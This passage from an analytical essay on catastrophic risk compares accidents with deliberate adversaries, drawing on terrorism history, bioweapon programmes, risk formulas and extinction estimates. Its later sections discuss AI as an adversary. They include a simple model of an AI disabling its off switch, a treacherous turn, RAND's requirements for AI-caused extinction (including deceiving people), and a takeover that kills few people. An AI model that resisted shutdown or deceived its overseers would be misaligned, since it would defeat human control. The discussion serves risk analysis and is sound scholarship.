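Crucitti, Latora and colleagues soon confirmed the contrast in models, using a different measure of how well a network functions, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* (2002). It is less certain how many real networks are scale-free. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) tested networks from many fields and found the strongest evidence of this structure in only 4% of them and the weakest in 52%. A few technological and biological networks passed the strict tests, but social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

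Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, replied that real data never follow a pure power law. Using a definition that allows for noise and deviations, they found that scale-free networks are not nearly so rare. *Scale-Free Networks beyond Power-Law Degree Distribution* (2023) agrees that more than two thirds of real networks show no statistically significant power law in the number of links per node, but proposes a related measure that fits better. *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025) notes that a network's links can be rearranged at random without changing how many each node has. The number of links per node alone therefore doesn't determine the network's structure.

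This dispute matters less for security than it may seem, because any network in which a few hubs carry most of the traffic is more vulnerable to deliberate attack than to scattered faults, even if it doesn't follow an exact power law. A better objection is that the experiment leaves out how real systems respond to damage. Engineers repair broken nodes and reroute traffic, while in a power grid the failure of one line can overload its neighbours.

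Real faults don't always strike at random either. CrowdStrike's faulty update hit airlines, hospitals and banks at the same time because they had all bought the same program. An accident that starts in a hub, or in a part that all the hubs share, can do much of what an attacker would do, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for such an accident to happen.

### Why a fixed probability misjudges an opponent

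After the attacks of September 2001, the United States combined 22 federal agencies into a Department of Homeland Security and had to decide what to protect. The national laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. In its simplest form,

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does.

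Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula is a poor guide to spending. It ignores correlations between the three factors, which are bound to exist when an opponent chooses the targets. Stronger defences at one airport lower its vulnerability, but they may also lower the threat there and raise it somewhere else, whereas stronger buildings in one city don't make an earthquake more likely in another.

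Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showed that estimating how likely an attack is can change how likely it is. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who expects the defender to be ready for the top two, and thinks the bottom two look hopeless, will choose the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker learned it. A less confident attacker might copy whatever the experts rank first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

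Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may find out other things. In the main example, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker has the resources for only one plan and picks the more promising.

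With nothing more to go on, the attacker picks B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which the defender has left open. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker can learn nothing | Attacker can learn whether B will work |
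|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence changes even though nothing about the defender, the weapons or the targets has changed.

Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because 28% of the time it will find that neither works and give up. That is true only of the number of attacks, and better information may still make an enemy more dangerous. The attacker gives up only when it would have failed anyway, and its overall chance of success is 72% if it can research both plans, compared with 60% if it can learn nothing.

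Past data can mislead in a similar way when skilled and unskilled attackers choose different attacks. In another invented example, skilled attackers succeed 50% of the time with attacks of type A and 91% with type B, while unskilled attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Skilled attackers have nearly always chosen A and unskilled ones have mostly chosen B, so the overall success rates are 46% for A and 11% for B. These rates make A look like the weakness to fix, but if the defender strengthens A, both groups may move to B, where each succeeds about twice as often.

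Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues (2010), who saw no fundamental difference between assigning probabilities to terrorists and assigning them to natural hazards or machines. Ezell and colleagues have a point in principle, since anyone can state a degree of belief about anything, but it is a mistake to state one without working out how the opponent will respond. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) considered it suitable to treat risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence. This is looser than treating risk as the product of the three, so it allows the threat to depend on the defences.

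### Working out what the opponent will do

Adversarial risk analysis tries to calculate the threat from the opponent's point of view. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it, the analyst takes one side, usually the defender's, and works through roughly these steps:

1. Estimate how much harm each attack would do against each possible defence.
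2. List what is unknown about the opponent, such as its aims, resources and beliefs, and give a probability to each possibility.
3. Draw one possible opponent at random from those probabilities and work out which attack would suit it best.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of simulated opponents that choose an attack is the estimated probability of that attack.
5. Choose the defence with the lowest expected loss.

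If π(a) is the probability of attack a, and L(d, a) is the expected loss when defence d meets that attack, the last step means choosing the d that minimises

Σ π(a) × L(d, a)

where the sum covers all the attacks. If the opponent can see the defences before it acts, the analyst has to work out π(a) again for each defence.

In the example of plans A and B, the defender may not know whether the attacker can test B in advance. If she thinks the chance that he can is below 62.5%, heavy protection against B gives fewer expected deaths. Above that, light protection against both plans gives fewer. Brown and Cox prefer the more cautious rule of choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Under this rule, she should protect lightly against both plans, whatever she believes about the attacker.

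Ordinary game theory also models an opponent who reacts, but it usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic when enemies hide them. They also say that game theory tends to lead to expensive defences because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible, while real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. That is a good reason to prefer their method for protecting an airport, but the case for preparing for the worst is stronger when one successful attack could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct a mistaken model.

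Researchers have applied the method to piracy, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019). It takes a lot of work because the analyst has to account for chance, uncertainty about the opponent's aims, and uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. The opponent might be guessing, reasoning about what the analyst will do, or reasoning about what the analyst expects it to do. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond two levels of such reasoning, except in highly structured games such as chess. This limit may not apply to an artificial agent.

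### What holds an adversary back

Intelligence makes an attack more likely to spread and to reach the last survivors, which raises g and e in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. But an adversary also has handicaps that an accident lacks, and most of these lower c, the chance that the catastrophe starts.

The most basic difference is that an adversary needs a motive and an accident does not. Many people want to kill their enemies, but hardly anyone wants to kill everybody. Terrorists and governments usually want territory, power or converts, and an attack that left no survivors would achieve none of these.

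Secrecy is another handicap, and it restores much of the argument from plan length. Every attempt gives somebody a chance to notice. Suppose an agent may retry each step as often as it likes, with an even chance of success each time, but each attempt carries a chance q that someone catches it and ends the plan. The chance of completing a step is then

(1 − q)s ÷ [(1 − q)s + q]

and a six-step plan succeeds this often:

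| Chance of capture at each attempt | Chance of completing six steps (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 2.4% |

With no risk of capture, an agent with unlimited time always succeeds eventually. A 10% risk cuts its chance of success to less than a third. Police and intelligence work is therefore valuable even if it catches only a small share of attempts, provided the plan is long and the agent needs many tries. It is much less useful against an agent that gets each step right the first time. At a 10% risk of capture, an agent with s = 0.9 would complete the plan about 50% of the time.

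Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough. Such an attacker could strike after an accident, such as a blackout or a bad harvest, has weakened everyone's defences. But a long wait has a similar drawback, because it gives members of a group time to quarrel, defect or confess.

Human adversaries also have to stay alive while they hunt down the remaining survivors, which takes food, fuel and transport in the middle of the disaster. Because they are human themselves, they could cause extinction only if they were willing to kill themselves last, a problem that a machine might not have.

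Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) point out in *Ecology of Terror Defense* that during the Cold War each side could deter the other by threatening to retaliate, but that this can no longer be the main way of containing enemies if they are terrorists. Unlike a state, a small group may have no cities to lose and no known location. Threats are least effective against people who already intend to die, so the few people with the most extreme motive are also the hardest to deter. The prospect of failure can still discourage them, because even someone who doesn't mind dying will usually want the attack to work.

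### Defences against chance and against an enemy

An intelligent adversary will target whichever site the defender neglects. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, showed in a mathematical model that the best policy against such an enemy is to spread resources so that the most vulnerable site becomes less attractive. When the danger is chance, it makes sense to spend money only where it does the most good. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its importance or risk.

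Even so, fortifying every possible target may not be worthwhile. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who decides how much effort to put into each target, either after the defender decides what to protect or at the same time. Better defences sometimes make the attacker give up because an attack no longer seems worth the effort, and sometimes make it try harder to compensate. As the number of targets grows, protecting them one by one becomes less effective because the attacker can turn to a weaker one.

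Zhuang and Bier concluded that this favours protection from natural disasters and all-hazards measures, which help whatever the cause. They suggested that the Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to emphasise terrorism so much more than natural disasters. They made an exception for intelligence and border security, which protect many targets at once. Their results are qualitative, and they did not intend the model for setting budgets. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) later treated all-hazards protection as a separate choice and studied how the outcome depends on which side moves first.

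Stored food is the clearest all-hazards measure against abrupt sunlight reduction, because it feeds the same number of people whether an asteroid, a volcano or a war has darkened the sky. It would also help if the war was deliberate, unless the enemy then attacked the granaries.

Refuges can be much less effective against an enemy who knows where they are than against a natural disaster. Suppose ten shelters each have a 50% chance of surviving a natural disaster, independently of one another. The chance that at least one survives is 99.9%. If an enemy has a list of all ten and, as in the earlier example, makes three passes with a 90% chance of reaching each shelter on each pass, the chance that any shelter escapes is about 1%. Publicizing a refuge helps people find it after an impact, but it would help an enemy just as much.

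Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a proposal by Jebari (2015) for isolated, self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground refuges, which might help against both a pandemic and an intelligent adversary. They also cite Beckstead (2015), who doubts that new refuges would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. His doubt is more convincing for a pandemic than for a determined adversary, because governments know roughly where most isolated peoples live and submarines have to return to port for food.

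| Measure | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Stored food | Works against darkness from any cause | Works unless the enemy destroys or seizes it |
| Published refuge | Easy for survivors to find | Easy for the enemy to find |
| Spare equipment | Useful if the spares don't share the same fault | Useful if the enemy can't reach all of it |
| Threat of punishment | Useless against nature, though it may make people more careful | Useful against those with something to lose |
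| Published risk estimates | Help people prepare | May show the enemy where to strike |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that threatening to punish people for accidents can also give those responsible a reason to hide a danger when they should report it. Similarly, a government that hides its weak points from enemies also hides them from the engineers and citizens who might have fixed them before an ordinary accident. Storing food in thousands of homes, farms and warehouses avoids most of this conflict between secrecy and openness, because everyone can know about the food without an enemy being able to destroy it all.

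## How close have human adversaries come?

Human adversaries have already caused a global catastrophe. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, about 3% of the world's population at the time and seven times the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. The governments that fought it wanted territory, power or survival and accepted mass death as a consequence, but none of them wanted humanity to die out. Only individuals and tiny groups have wanted everyone dead, and they have killed very few people.

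### Who would press the button?

Researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but neglected the people who might use them, according to Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*. Torres imagines a "doomsday button" that anyone could press, and asks who would press it in order to cause extinction. Such a person would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning that they want every other human being dead. Torres lists five types of agent that might deliberately destroy humanity or civilisation:

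| Type | Examples | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | None yet | Possibly something unrelated to people |
| People with private grievances | The Columbine school killers, 1999 | Revenge; they killed 13 people, then themselves |
| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, who took hostages in 2010; Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber | Lee wanted people to stop having children; Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society |
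| Religious terrorists | Aum Shinrikyo, Islamic State | A final war that the faithful would win or survive |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Territory or control |

These examples are weak evidence that many people would try to cause extinction. Torres concedes that no notable group has been both suicidal and omnicidal. The Heaven's Gate cult was suicidal, but its 39 members killed only themselves. Torres often has to guess about individuals, saying that the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button and that Lee probably would have. The guess about Columbine is reasonable, since one of the killers, Eric Harris, wrote in his journal that no one should survive. But a real plan might take years and need other people's help, while pressing an imaginary button takes a second.

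The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, called in its manifesto for human extinction by engineered viruses, though it is not known to have attacked anyone. Another group, R.I.S.E., planned to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a small band of its own members, so it did not seek complete extinction.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) explains why such groups are so rare. Among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But one person would currently find this much harder than a group would, and a group usually needs a shared ideology. Few ideologies call for the death of everyone, including their own believers. Some philosophers have discussed a form of utilitarianism that might justify killing everyone to end suffering, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted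 it.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts dangerous agents by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. On this scheme, R.I.S.E. had the first aim, Kaczynski the second, Aum the third and the Gaia Liberation Front the fourth.

Torres also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. It might well be people who never wanted one. A government that keeps a nuclear arsenal accepts some risk of a nuclear winter, even if it wants only to deter its enemies. In a 2016 paper, Torres says that far more agents might cause extinction by accident than on purpose. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle whether accidental or deliberate extinction is more likely, because someone who wants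 extinction can keep trying.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, which began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, is the best-documented case of a private group that sought weapons of mass destruction. Much of the evidence comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with imprisoned members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the findings on biological weapons.

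By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, plus offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were working on.

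In 1985 Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive, and finally that the cult should cause it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent heavily and won hardly any votes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, say that Aum sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. This conflicts with Bleek's account, in which the cult expected its members to survive.

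Between 1990 and 1993, Aum repeatedly tried to spread two biological agents in and around Tokyo. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. The most likely reason is that the cult never had a dangerous form of either agent. But Bleek thinks it would probably have failed even with dangerous forms, because it would have struggled to produce the agents, handle them safely and spread them effectively. Its members had degrees but lacked the practical skill that comes from long experience with such organisms.

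Aum then relied on chemical weapons. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports that its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. Other counts of the dead differ by one. An earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto had killed eight. Aum was wealthy and wanted a world war, but the two attacks killed about twenty people in total.

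Secrecy hampered the cult's efforts to build weapons. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace its purchases, and it dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 because it thought a raid was coming. But the police missed an excellent chance to stop it in 1993. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

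Asahara concluded from his failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts this, but agrees that successful bioterrorism is harder than people often suggest. He also warns against complacency, because Aum's work was often inept, the group kept trying after each failure, and a later group might be more competent.

### The Soviet programme

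The Soviet Union had the staff, money and expertise that Aum lacked. It ran a biological weapons programme from the 1920s until 1992. In 1972 it signed the treaty that bans such weapons, then secretly expanded the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, six times Aum's membership in Japan. Other estimates are lower but still in the tens of thousands.

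Alibek said that the strategic weapons were for a total war against the United States and its allies. Historians cannot fully check his account because Russia has not opened the military archives. The programme was secret, so it could hardly have deterred anyone. It makes more sense as preparation for a war that Soviet leaders still wanted their country to win, even if they accepted enormous numbers of deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to build a weapon that could cause human extinction, but they warn that a breakdown of the treaty, or the logic of mutual destruction, could give governments a reason to try.

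The best-documented deaths from the Soviet programme came from an accident, the escape of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. The clearest case of deliberate use by a state is Japan's biological warfare in China before and during the Second World War. In the records that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, a typical attack caused 330 casualties, and one attack started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Even that death toll is only a three-hundredth of the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe.

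Aum wanted mass death but lacked the practical skill to cause it, and that skill can spread. The Soviet Union could probably have killed a great many people, but its leaders never found a war in which this would have served them. They feared retaliation and the risk that a disease would reach their own people, but these concerns would mean little to a group like the Gaia Liberation Front.

### Three estimates of extinction by biological attack

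Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk. They call the results first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

The first method was a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use these two figures as the ends of their range, though the lower one is an estimate for natural pandemics, not attacks.

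The second method starts with research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. An earlier risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, which the assessment considered about as serious as accidents. They multiply it by four to cover the rest of the world, then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse:

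yearly risk = (0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000

They admit that the last factor is somewhat arbitrary. The method assumes that accidents and adversaries each contribute half of the result, so it cannot show which is more dangerous.

The third method extrapolates from past violence. The number of deaths in terrorist attacks and wars roughly follows a power law, so very large events are rare but not vanishingly so. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the estimated law is

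P(an attack kills at least x people) = x^(−0.5)

The likelihood of an attack is proportional to its death toll raised to the power −0.5, so an attack that kills 100 times as many people is ten times less likely. By this formula, about one attack in 71,000 would kill five billion people. With one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, the yearly risk is about 1 in 700,000. For war, the exponent is −0.41. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons would be responsible for 10% of the most extreme cases.

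| Method | Yearly risk | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Not given | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 |
| Pathogen research | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, mainly because the methods measure different things. Conference participants could allow for technology that did not exist yet. The other two methods rely on current research and past attacks, which is why Millett and Snyder-Beattie call them conservative. Each also depends on a guess about the step from a huge death toll to extinction, for which there is no data.

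The power-law figure for terrorism is probably too high as an estimate of past risk. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone (five people). If only one attack in 42 is deadly, the risk falls to about 1 in 300,000 a century. Counting chemical attacks such as Aum's would make the correction smaller. The method also puts the risk from terrorists at nearly three times the risk from states at war, which is hard to believe given how Aum compares with the Soviet Union.

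A deeper problem with extending the curve from attacks with 5,000 casualties to attacks with five billion is that it assumes the same pattern holds over a millionfold increase. The curve was fitted to bombs, poisons and failed experiments, so we cannot use it to determine whether a disease could reach isolated islands or what would happen if mass killing became much easier.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

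In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. In reality, making one takes a large industrial effort, but nobody knew this before scientists worked out the physics.

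His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He argues that, at present, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everybody condemns, and no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

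The danger grows with the number of people who have the means. If a share f of people would use a weapon of this kind, and N people can make it, then

P(at least one user) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that f is one in a million. If a thousand people can make the weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.1%. If a million can, the chance is 63%, and if ten million can, at least one of them would almost certainly use it.

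This calculation assumes that motive and skill are unrelated. They may not be, because people who spend ten years training as scientists usually have careers and colleagues they care about. But trained scientists can still become attackers. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

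Another objection is that defence may improve as quickly as attack. The same biology that could help an attacker also produces faster tests and vaccines, and governments can spend far more on it than a cult can. This argument is weakest for a weapon that does most of its damage before anyone notices, because defenders then have little time to respond. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about how soon biotechnology will give small groups such power. Some think technical obstacles will persist, while others think they will mostly disappear in time.

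The hypothesis is also less about extinction than its name suggests. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of people die, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. Home-made nuclear bombs could easily do that much damage, but each bomber would choose their own target, and few would choose remote farms. If many people had cheap weapons of mass destruction, a global catastrophe would be much more likely, but extinction would still require a weapon that spread by itself or an attacker who hunted down the survivors.

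The most serious objection is that the remedy could enable tyranny. Bostrom considers preventive policing effective enough to catch nearly everyone who tries to use a black ball, which could mean monitoring the whole population all the time. He recognises the danger and does not claim that such a system would be worth having in every case. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how a frightened government might introduce universal surveillance after a terrorist attack, and a later government could use it to impose permanent totalitarian rule. That would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, and the attack that led to it might have killed only a few thousand people.

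For now, controls on the most dangerous materials and research make more sense than universal surveillance. They affect far fewer people, and Aum's fear of being traced suggests that they can slow even a well-funded group.

### Does AI give novices the missing skill?

AI models could in principle make the number of capable people grow faster, by explaining what a novice would otherwise have to learn from an expert. The best test of this so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

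Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. The result is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It fits Bleek's view that Aum lacked practical skill more than information.

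AI companies have reported more worrying findings about newer models. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" capability in biology, a level that covers meaningful help to novices with known threats. It did this at first as a precaution, without definitive evidence that a model could give such help.

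These findings are consistent with the trial, because Hong and colleagues tested novices with models about a year older than Mythos 5, while Anthropic was describing groups that already have money and trained staff. Aum was more like those groups. A model that could find mistakes in a failing project might have helped the cult more than it would help a beginner, although it could not have supplied all the practical experience. As of early October 2026, nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with this year's models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

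Anthropic's warning also applies to the model without its safeguards, a version the public cannot normally use. A company can keep safeguards in place only while it controls the model. If developers release equally capable models for public download, users will be able to remove the safeguards.

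## Could an AI be the adversary?

An artificial intelligence could in principle be more skilled than Aum Shinrikyo or the Soviet Union. It could also have a goal that has nothing to do with people, who might die because they were in its way. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A terrorist with an AI adviser is still a human adversary, but if people lose control of an AI, the adversary may be the AI itself.

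### Why a machine might resist

Whatever its goal, a system will usually get further if it keeps running and has more money, computers and freedom to act. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such things can have instrumental value, meaning they help achieve something else. A system that plans ahead might therefore resist a shutdown without fearing or hating anyone.

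Suppose an AI would complete its task with probability p if nobody interfered, and there is a chance q that people switch it off first. It could disable the switch, but there is a chance r that people notice and stop it anyway. Then

chance of success if it leaves the switch alone = p × (1 − q)

chance of success if it disables the switch = p × (1 − r)

Disabling the switch raises the AI's chance of success whenever r is smaller than q. If p is 90%, q is 20% and r is 5%, the chance rises from 72% to 85.5%.

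The result can change if the developers have also made the system value human control. Let v be the value it places on leaving the switch alone, on a scale where completing the task is worth 1. It now resists only if

p × (q − r) > v

With the same invented figures, the left side is 0.135, so a system that values human control at least a seventh as much as its task will leave the switch alone. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that a capable AI need not seek power or resist people. The argument describes what happens if developers get the goal wrong, but it doesn't show that they will.

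Developers could fail in several ways to give an AI the aims they intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. It also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' aims during training and reveals different priorities once it is capable enough. Such a system could pass ordinary tests undetected.

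The risk depends on the kind of AI. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that systems trained to copy human behaviour pose little risk of extinction, but that long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible pose a large risk. Today's leading models fall in between, because developers first train them to imitate human writing and then reward them for completing tasks.

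### Whose intention?

If such a system killed people, its makers would have caused the deaths by accident, even though the victims faced an adversary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example of this involving AI.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort such disasters by intention. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and ask whether an intention to kill lay behind it and, if so, whose. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one that it matches, and each category has a story:

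| Who intended to kill? | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots run the economy, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and people starve |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a bigger one until there is a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | People who want everyone dead rehearse their attack in a simulated world |
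| An AI | Two AI systems seize power, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the remaining people as raw material |

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if someone meant to kill any of the victims, much as the law may treat a murder that also kills bystanders. The drone war is therefore intentional under their definition, although no government in the story wants humanity to die out. It would be an accident under a definition that required someone to intend extinction itself.

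Four of the five categories involve an intention to kill because of how the scheme divides up intention, so that count has no bearing on probability. The stories' endings are more informative, because the first four stop when most or nearly all people are dead, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain how the last survivors would die. The fifth is the only story in which anyone sets out to kill the people who are left.

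### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would have disproved it. They didn't count a collapse of society as extinction.

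Vermeer explained the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study at length. The researchers considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and the climate route gave two different answers:

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way | All the world's warheads would produce less soot than the Chicxulub impact and could not contaminate all farmland |
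| Pathogens | They could not rule it out | The AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Ordinary global warming | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Deliberate heating with much more powerful greenhouse gases | Yes | Somebody would have to organise production on an industrial scale and hide it |

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The study says that deliberate heating is a true extinction threat that may disprove the hypothesis, but that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

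According to the researchers, an AI would need four things, and without any one of them it would fail:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

If a pandemic killed most people, the power stations and data centres that an AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would still have to find the survivors.

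Vermeer states the study's most important result for comparing accidents with adversaries: "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." Each scenario would require an actor who was deliberately trying to cause extinction, and who would still have to overcome major obstacles. This agrees with the evidence on nuclear winter, which would probably leave survivors whether the war began by accident or on purpose.

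However, the result covers only the routes that RAND studied. It leaves out mirror bacteria, the most likely candidate for an accident that spreads everywhere by itself. RAND also warns that a collapse could leave people so vulnerable that the next natural catastrophe might kill everyone left. Nobody would have intended that extinction, so the finding about accidents is convincing for a single disaster but not for a series.

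### Does an AI have to kill people to take control?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to draw attention to existential risks, replied that RAND had set the bar too high. It argued that those who seize power usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

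The deaths in Rotterdam were about 0.013% of the Dutch population. The same share of today's world population is roughly a million people, a tenth of the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. If the comparison holds, an AI could take over the world while killing too few people to count as a global catastrophe, and the danger of extinction would come afterwards.

But one surrender is weak evidence. The Dutch were already losing a ground war, and most of them could expect to survive an occupation. The German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians, a share of the population over six times as large as the Dutch share, and Britain did not surrender. Nearly two hundred governments would have to give in to an AI, and some would have nuclear weapons.

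The Observatory is more convincing about what would happen after a takeover. An AI in control wouldn't need to hide its factories, and it could order people to do work that it couldn't do itself. It could also search for survivors as many times as it liked. But people who could no longer resist would be less of a threat, so it would have less reason to kill them. Human conquerors usually need their subjects' labour and taxes, but an AI with a machine economy might not. People's survival would then depend on whether the AI's goal gave it a reason to keep them alive.

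The Observatory also objects that a superintelligent AI might use methods that nobody at RAND thought of. That is true, but no study could answer this objection. RAND's results are best understood as showing that the familiar methods are harder to use than people often assume.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

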